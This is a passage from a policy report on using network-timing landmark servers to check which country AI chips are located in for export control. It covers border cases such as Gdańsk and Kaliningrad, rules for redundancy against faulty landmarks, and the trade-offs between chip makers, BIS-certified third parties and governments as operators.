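However, Taiwan also governs the Kinmen islands, which are within about 10 km of the mainland near Xiamen. A chip there could not pass the location check with an overhead of 0.1 ms, wherever the landmark was.

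### Gdańsk and Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of the country. IAPS puts the city of Kaliningrad about 100 km from Gdańsk, though its estimate for leasing a fibre between them assumes 78 miles, or about 125 km. The country test depends on a shorter distance, since Russian territory begins about 65 km from Gdańsk, on a strip of sand called the Vistula Spit.

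One well-connected landmark is still enough to rule out Russia. According to Lyten (2026), the battery company plans an AI data centre as part of an industrial hub in Gdańsk and expects to finish its feasibility study by the end of the year. Baxtel lists an Artnet data centre about 4 km from the site, with a link to the POM-IX exchange. With an overhead of 0.2 ms, a landmark at Artnet would give a chip at Lyten's site a bound of about 26 km at fibre speed or 39 km at vacuum speed, both well short of Russia.

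The link to the local exchange matters more than the 4 km. If Lyten's and Artnet's Internet providers exchanged traffic only in Warsaw, each message would travel more than 560 km in each direction, and the bound would include all of Kaliningrad. A planner should therefore require the two providers to exchange traffic in Gdańsk.

IAPS warns that somebody with a chip in Kaliningrad could add delay until the estimated area covered both Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. This would fool a system that checks only whether the chip *could* be in Gdańsk, but it would not fool a country test.

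A faster connection would not help a chip in Kaliningrad pass the check either. Kaliningrad's traffic to the rest of Russia uses a submarine cable to Kingisepp, near Estonia, which Interfax's *Rostelecom completes repairs of submarine cable in Baltic Sea* (2025) describes as connecting the region to the country's main network. A reply routed through Kingisepp to Gdańsk would take at least 15 ms. IAPS estimates that a private fibre to Gdańsk would cost about $7,800 to $117,000 a month. This would cut the RTT from Kaliningrad to about 1.25 ms, still almost twice the 0.65 ms limit, and spending more on the fibre would not help because light would travel through it at the same speed.

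A larger project near Gdańsk needs its own server. WBS Power (2026) is developing a campus with a target capacity of 3.2 GW at Lublewo, about 65 km north-west of the city and 120 km from Russian territory. A landmark in Gdańsk would be between the campus and the border, 65 km from Russia. The campus's bound from that landmark would be at least 97 km, so its chips would fail the check even though they would be farther from the border than chips in the city.

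The exclave also forces cables into long detours. RETN, a network operator, describes a route from Kaunas in Lithuania to Białystok in Poland through Suwałki, in the narrow corridor between Kaliningrad and Belarus. The Lithuanian port of Klaipėda is about 220 km from Gdańsk, but a message that went through Kaunas, Suwałki, Białystok and Warsaw would travel about 860 km, a stretch of 3.9 times the direct distance. A landmark in one country is therefore a poor substitute for one in the other.

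This could soon matter, because Poland and the three Baltic states want to build at least two very large AI data centres together, according to Gdańsk University of Technology's *The Gdańsk Tech among the partners in the construction of the Baltic* (2025). In Lithuania, the choice of city would make a large difference, because Vilnius is only about 30 km from Belarus, which is also embargoed, while Kaunas is nearly 70 km from Kaliningrad and farther than that from Belarus.

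### How many landmarks each border needs

Suppose a city's chips are all within 20 km of one landmark, the route stretch is 1.5, and the overhead is 0.2 ms. The largest distance bound for any chip is then 50 km at fibre speed or 75 km at vacuum speed. If the landmark is farther than that from prohibited ground, it can certify every chip in the city.

**One city landmark is enough** to tell Seoul from China, and is also enough for Taichung, Hanoi, Helsinki, Abu Dhabi, Hrazdan and Ekibastuz. It is enough for Gdańsk and Dubai if the check assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, but if it assumes vacuum speed, the outermost chips might fail.

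Abu Dhabi and Dubai each need a landmark server. The cities are about 120 km apart, so a server in Abu Dhabi could only show that a chip in Dubai is within about 200 km of that server, a radius that reaches Iranian territory. The trial's server count included only Abu Dhabi, so it would have to increase by one.

A planner should not rely on Iran's isolation to tell chips there apart from chips in neighbouring countries. During a nationwide shutdown that began on 28 February 2026, Cloudflare saw Iran's traffic fall to well under 1% of its previous level, and few chips there could have replied to a landmark. But Iran restored access in the second quarter, according to *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026). A rule written in March that assumed Iran was unreachable would have been out of date within months.

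A landmark for chips at Hrazdan would work better in Hrazdan itself than in Yerevan or Tbilisi. Yerevan, the capital, is the obvious choice, and the Internet Society's *Armenian Internet Exchange* shows that the ArmIX exchange already has a RIPE Atlas anchor. But Yerevan is about 42 km from Hrazdan and only about 45 km from Iran. A chip at Hrazdan would get a bound of at least 63 km from Yerevan, which is more than the distance to Iran, so it would fail the check. Tbilisi is too close to Russia. If one of Georgia's land cables broke, a landmark in Hrazdan might report its readings late, but the readings would not change. EVN Report identifies those cables as a weak point in Armenia's international connections.

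Ekibastuz needs a local server for a similar reason. A server in Astana, about 280 km away, would give a bound of more than 400 km, which would reach into Russia, less than 300 km from Astana. A landmark in a neighbouring country could be worse. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) examined routes between measuring devices in five countries, mostly in Central Asia, and found that 42.4% of the routes from Kazakhstan passed through Russia.

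The backup for Helsinki's landmark should also be in Finland. When ships damaged cables in the Baltic Sea, "the Internet routed around damage", as Kisteleki (2025) put it, but a new route can be longer. Even under good network conditions, a server in Stockholm could only place a chip in Helsinki within about 600 km of Stockholm, which would not rule out Kaliningrad, about 500 km from Stockholm.

**Several landmarks near the chips** are needed for Seoul, if the test must strictly exclude North Korea, and for any group of data centres spread along Finland's south-eastern coast. At Hamina, where Google has a data centre 35 km from Russia, the landmark would have to be within 10 km of the data centre if the test assumes signals travel at fibre speed, or within about 2 km if it assumes they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Taiwan's west coast also needs several landmarks, but only because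 it is long. Each server there can cover a wide area.

**Other evidence** is necessary where a signal could travel to prohibited territory and back within the overhead time. For an overhead of 0.2 ms, that means any site within 20 km of prohibited territory at fibre speed, or 30 km at vacuum speed. Kinmen is one example. Another is Paju, north-west of Seoul, where the telecoms company LG Uplus is building a large data centre about 10 km from North Korea. A nearby landmark could still rule out China as the location of a chip in Paju, and inspectors could look for any unexplained cable or radio link leading north. A landmark in Kinmen could not rule out China, which is just across the water, so a regulator would have to inspect the chips there in person.

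## Who should run the landmarks, and how to guard against a bad one

A chip signs its reply, so anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that it answered. But only the landmark measures how long the reply took, and others cannot verify that measurement afterwards. A regulator therefore has to trust the landmark or design the check so that one bad landmark cannot determine the result.

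### What a bad landmark can do

Suppose the register puts a landmark 120 km from a straight border. At fibre speed, a round trip to the border takes 1.2 ms, so the register certifies any chip that replies in less time. The table shows three ways this could go wrong, assuming a route stretch of 1.5 and a response overhead of 0.2 ms.

| Fault | Chip's true location | True RTT | What the regulator sees | Result |
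|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landmark reports too short a time | 50 km beyond the border | 2.75 ms | 1.1 ms, a disc of 110 km | False certificate |
| The landmark reports too long a time | Permitted ground, 30 km from the landmark | 0.65 ms | 2.75 ms, a disc of 275 km | "Cannot tell" |
| The landmark is really at the border | 50 km beyond the border | 0.95 ms | 0.95 ms, a disc of 95 km in the wrong place | False certificate |

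These faults can be accidental. A program that subtracts too much for the equipment's response time will shorten every reading, and a clerk who copies an address incorrectly will put the disc in the wrong place. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who gained control of a landmark could also falsify its times directly, without interfering with the network between it and the chip.

A landmark that reports too long a time wastes an inspector's trip and casts doubt on an honest owner, while one that reports too short a time can hide a whole cluster of smuggled chips for as long as the fault lasts. Slow readings from honest landmarks nearby can't disprove the false certificate, because they don't show where the chips are. If a single certificate is enough to pass the check, adding landmarks increases the risk, since each new one could be bad.

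### How many landmarks have to agree

Requiring more than one certificate guards against a bad landmark. Let *f* be the largest number of landmarks that could be bad at once, among those whose certificates count for a site. If *f* + 1 of them certify a chip, at least one of those certificates is honest, and one honest certificate is enough to show that the chip is not on prohibited ground.

The rule also has to protect honest owners. The *f* bad landmarks might report long times or not report at all, so an honest chip must be able to get all *f* + 1 certificates from the others:

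landmarks able to certify the site = (*f* + 1) + *f* = 2*f* + 1

| Bad landmarks allowed for (*f*) | Certificates required | Landmarks able to certify the site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |

If each landmark independently had a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least two out of three were bad would be about 0.03%. A regulator on a tight budget could install two landmarks and require a certificate from both. A smuggled chip still couldn't pass if one landmark were bad, but every chip that hadn't been smuggled could fail until somebody repaired the landmark.

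Near a border, allowing for one bad landmark triples the number of servers. To certify chips in Gdańsk, all three landmarks would have to be in or around the city, because one in Warsaw would give a bound of more than 400 km, which reaches Russia. Far from prohibited territory, landmarks already planned can often provide the extra certificates. Assuming fibre speed, a stretch of 1.5 and an overhead of 0.5 ms, those in Frankfurt, London and Milan could each certify a chip in Paris.

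The invented country with six data centres falls between these cases. Three hosts can certify site D, so it could lose one and still pass. Sites B, C and E have two hosts each, enough to guard against a false certificate but not against an outage. Sites A and F still need new hosts.

Sometimes no single disc clears a site, but the overlap of several does. In that case, every point of prohibited ground must lie outside at least *f* + 1 discs. If two landmarks clear a site only as a pair, the planner could guard against one false reading by putting a second server at each location, for four in total. A third server at each location would let honest chips pass even if one server failed.

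All of this assumes that the landmarks fail independently. Three servers in one rack, with the same software and the same administrator, can go wrong together. The planner should therefore put the landmarks in different buildings and, as far as possible, under different operators.

### A test with landmarks that nobody trusts

Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* for blockchains, whose computers do not trust one another but may need to check where a member is. Each landmark within 2,000 km of the claimed location exchanges 20 signed messages with the computer being checked and keeps the lowest round-trip time (RTT). It converts that time into a distance using a curve fitted to earlier measurements.

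For each compass direction, the system then uses each landmark's measurement to calculate how far the computer could be from its claimed location. It discards the smallest distances, in proportion to the share of landmarks that might report false times, because a falsely short time would produce a small distance. It then keeps the smallest remaining distance for each direction. The computer's "uncertainty" is the largest of these distances across all directions.

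Sheng and colleagues prove that the computer cannot be farther than this distance from its claimed location. The proof assumes that the number of dishonest landmarks stays within the system's limit and that no honest landmark underestimates a distance. A fitted curve can produce an underestimate when a connection is unusually fast, so a regulator who adopted the scheme should instead calculate distances using the speed of light in fibre or a vacuum.

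The researchers tested the system on 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States. They used their own cloud servers as the smaller sets of landmarks and other RIPE Atlas devices as the largest set.

| Landmarks | Honest devices with an uncertainty under 100 km | Under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

Another 206 devices, in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba, falsely claimed to be in the mainland United States. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a limit of 1,000 km would have caught every false claim. Even with 450 landmarks, though, that limit would also have rejected 5% of the honest devices. At fibre speed, only about 67% of honest devices would have met it.

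Those results assume that every landmark is honest. When Sheng and colleagues allowed for nine of the 450 landmarks (2%) being bad, the error rate was 12%, probably because the nearest landmarks tend to give the smallest readings, so discarding the nine smallest removes much of the best evidence. With three landmarks placed close to a data centre, discarding one reading would lose much less, because the next would be nearly as good.

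Sheng and colleagues found that the system might tolerate up to 10% of landmarks being bad if it ignored a 60-degree sector around the direction of greatest uncertainty. Ignoring a sector might suit a blockchain, but in a test of which country a chip is in, that sector could contain the border.

### Checking where the landmarks are

Landmarks can keep checking one another's positions after the planner has chosen the sites. If a round trip between two landmarks is too fast for the distance between their registered addresses, at least one address is wrong, but the timing doesn't show which. A third landmark can often show which address is wrong if it is close enough to one of the two.

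The misplaced RIPE Atlas probe in the B200 test gave an impossible reading of this kind. Alpay and Alpay looked for the location consistent with the most discs and discarded the disc that did not fit. Under the redundancy rule with *f* = 1, that probe could not have certified the chip by itself.

But the number of discs that agree can be misleading, because a slow reply produces a large disc that is consistent with almost any location. An operator should count only landmarks close enough to expose the error.

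Timing also cannot fix a landmark's position precisely. Suppose two landmarks are 5 km apart, with a stretch of 1.5 and only 0.05 ms of overhead. At fibre speed, the reading shows only that they are within 12.5 km of each other, which is too imprecise where the border gap is 10 km. An inspector therefore has to visit the building, record its coordinates and seal the server. After that, regular timing between the landmarks can serve as an alarm. If somebody moved one landmark 10 km farther along the cable, the round trip would take at least 0.1 ms longer, and the operator could ignore that landmark's certificates until an inspector had revisited it.

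Simultaneous pings between landmarks guard against a server in the wrong place, but a landmark could return correct timings to its neighbours and still report a false time for one particular chip. Guarding against that requires a second landmark timing the same chip. The American Security Fund and GeoComply therefore overstate the protection when they argue that simultaneous pings between fixed servers would stop anyone from compromising a single point in the network.

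Inspectors can also take a chip to a known location and have the landmarks time it without warning. If a landmark reports a time shorter than light would need to cover the distance, the landmark is faulty or its operator is dishonest.

### Comparing the possible operators

An operator needs to be willing to report bad news, able to protect its servers, and free to keep them in the host country. Somebody also needs the power to act when an owner refuses to take part. No candidate does well on all of these.

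| Operator | Conflict of interest | Physical security | Host-country consent | Power to refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | High, because it sells the chips | Good if it controls its own racks | Usually just a commercial lease | Strong, through future sales and support |
| Third party certified by BIS | Lower, unless chip owners choose and pay it | BIS can set the standard | A lease, though the host may object to its link with BIS | None of its own; it reports to BIS |
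| Government | Little commercial interest, but political pressure | Strong on its own premises, weaker in rented space | Needed for an official server abroad | Strong, through licences and penalties |
| Commercial geolocation firm | Interest in selling the system | Varies, especially in rented cloud space | Usually just a commercial lease | None over the chips |
| Several states | Rival interests that can offset each other | Each state can guard its own servers | Needed, probably by treaty | Whatever the treaty allows |

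**Chip makers** are the furthest ahead. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies such as Nvidia and AMD build the landmark network, with BIS periodically asking exporters or owners to start a check. The companies would have to provide the chips' keys and software anyway.

Nvidia announced wider export-control compliance programmes on 30 November 2026. They require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software is free and also monitors the chips' health. It lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records are used in BIS audits, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia also visits customer sites after delivery.

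The announcement left out much of what a regulator would need to know. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered, or say what would happen to a company that refused or whether BIS would see the data outside audits. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations reportedly support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on, so it would not cover older chips such as the H200.

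Fleet Intelligence uses both server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Telemetry is data the owner's equipment reports about itself, so a dishonest owner may be able to alter it. A regulator using the system for a country test should base certificates on the delays alone.

Nvidia's main advantage is its commercial power. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Few neoclouds could easily give up their relationship with their main supplier.

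But the same company earns money from every sale, and US law could give it a reason to avoid looking closely. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia is not liable for what happens after a distributor resells a chip unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert it. A suspicious location reading could contribute to that knowledge. Under BIS guidance, companies must not deliberately avoid relevant information, but it would be hard to prove that a company had left a gap in its network for that reason. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Jensen Huang, which may help, but Nvidia would still be supervising itself.

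CSET recommends using a third party certified by BIS as the operator, to avoid conflicts of interest. The operator would run both the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports. One company could serve chips from Nvidia, AMD and other designers, so each designer would not need its own server beside the same data centre.

CSET treats reporting as a separate responsibility. It wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to report when it is somewhere else, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This would fill a gap, because even an honestly run landmark network may have no record of a resold chip's new registered address.

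Certification would still leave a conflict of interest if data-centre owners could choose and pay their own operator, because they would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. BIS should assign the operator, or collect a fee from exporters and pay the operator directly. Certification would also take time to set up. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting the outside auditors they propose for inspections.

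**A government** could run the servers itself and punish owners who refused to cooperate. But Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they favour methods in which companies do most of the work. A US agency would also need the host's agreement to keep an enforcement server in, say, Kuala Lumpur. An embassy could protect the server, but might be too far from the data centres or have a poor network route to them.

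The host government could also run the landmarks. It has legal authority over the building and may want to enforce its own permit rules, as Malaysia does. But it may also want the checks to pass so that its companies can keep buying chips, so its certificates would be more convincing alongside those of an operator with no stake in those sales.

**Commercial geolocation firms** have the necessary skills and, in some cases, large networks. GeoComply's technology is on more than 200 million devices. The American Security Fund and GeoComply propose landmarks controlled by "trusted entities" in friendly jurisdictions. They cite the US Treasury's sanctions office, which recommends that financial companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in embargoed countries. That recommendation is a good precedent for making companies check locations, but it is not evidence that network timing can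 tell two sides of a nearby border apart. GeoComply would also benefit commercially from wider demand for location checks.

### Landmarks run by several states

An international agreement on AI would pose a harder problem, because the states checking one another might be rivals. Petrie and colleagues argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it would be extremely difficult to find or create an inspector that all the major powers trusted. They propose instead putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-proof case, with an open design that every state could examine. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the processor's rules. One possible rule would let a chip run only if it could prove it was near trusted landmarks.

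The redundancy rule can guard against a dishonest landmark operator if the states count governments instead of servers. Suppose states A, B and C each run a landmark near a data centre, and certificates from any two states are enough. No single state can then certify a chip falsely or prevent an honest chip from passing, provided the other two behave honestly. If A ran ten more servers, their certificates would still count as one, because one government could corrupt all of them.

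Two rival states running the landmarks by themselves cannot guard against both wrongful blocking and false passes. Either state can block a chip if it needs certificates from both, and either can pass a chip falsely if one certificate is enough. To prevent both problems, they would need a third operator that both accept, or an agreement that a missing certificate leads to a joint inspection instead of an automatic penalty.

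The landmarks would also have to be in different places from those in an export-control network. A landmark in China adds little under US export rules. But if a treaty permitted chips at declared sites in China, a country test would need landmarks there, and China would have to let foreign operators install and inspect them.

### Sharing the work between operators

Where neighbouring jurisdictions are hard to tell apart, BIS could require certificates from two landmarks run by different operators. This would make it less important to find one perfect operator for export controls. Nvidia might run one landmark, a certified third party another, and the host government or a commercial firm a third. Nvidia's commercial interest would matter less if its certificate counted only when an unrelated operator reached the same result.

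BIS should keep the registry of chips, set the distance limits and decide what happens after a failed check. The operators would report RTTs and signed replies, so that BIS could calculate each disc itself. One operator might be enough far from prohibited territory, where a false certificate is less likely to help a smuggler.

Extra landmarks would not protect against a failure that affected all the operators. If somebody copied a chip's secret key, a decoy could give every landmark a fast and properly signed reply. The chip's maker would therefore need close supervision even if it ran none of the landmarks.

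### Objections from industry and from China

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities" to its chips, according to Vietnam Star. Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, similarly argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that any tracking system would become a cybersecurity weakness and could reveal sensitive locations. He added that owners could send the pings through a proxy or disable them.

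The possibility of using a proxy is a weak objection to timing checks, because relaying messages to the real chip makes the chip look farther away, and disabling its replies leaves it without a certificate. The security concern is stronger. The chip only has to sign a number for the landmark, not accept remote commands, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip's firmware does nothing else. Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence as open source, which lets customers inspect the monitoring program but not necessarily the firmware.

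The records are also sensitive, since anyone who stole them would learn where the world's AI data centres are. For a country test, the operator could delete the detailed timings once BIS had checked them and keep only the result and its expiry date. For a site test, the operator has to keep the timings to compare with later readings, so BIS should use site tests only where the address matters.

Another fear is that a location check could become a way to turn chips off. Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that the company again ruled out a kill switch when it introduced its tracking service. The Chip Security Act would not direct the government to require a kill switch.

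A good technical reason to keep it that way is that a broken cable or a bad landmark can make a chip fail the location check even when its reported location is true, and an automatic shutdown could then close a whole data centre. Refusing future sales after an investigation is slower but much safer. Petrie and colleagues' proposal to stop chips whose location cannot be proved would need especially high redundancy and a long grace period.

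Beijing's objection matters most for chips that the US allows Chinese customers to buy. Those chips are allowed in mainland China, so the US could leave them out of the landmark system without weakening the country test for other chips. Leaving them out would not satisfy buyers elsewhere who worry about US surveillance. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that a badly designed Chip Security Act could damage the trust that US chip sales depend on. Landmarks run partly by the host country or an independent firm would be easier to defend than a network accountable only to the US government.

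Companies also object to the burden. Hoefer expects honest US firms to pay for unproven systems and report false alarms while sophisticated smugglers carry on. He also considered tracking infeasible at scale without more international cooperation than existed. Nvidia's coverage of more than 100,000 GPUs has since weakened the claim about scale, though it does not show how accurate the system is near a border. Cooperation is still a constraint because a host government can order a landmark to close. Closure would stop the certificates but would not help a diverted chip get one.

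Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new US licence rules risked "vilifying an entire region". His customers in Malaysia had already passed background checks and now faced more compliance requirements. But he said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval. BIS could create an explicit incentive by processing applications faster for data centres that passed a landmark test before their chips arrived.

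CSET suggests letting each responsible company choose a method at first, then having BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. During the trial, BIS could have two operators time the same chips near a border where the two sides are hard to tell apart, and compare their readings. It could also switch off one landmark at a time, without warning the other operators, to see how many chips whose locations were reported truthfully still passed.
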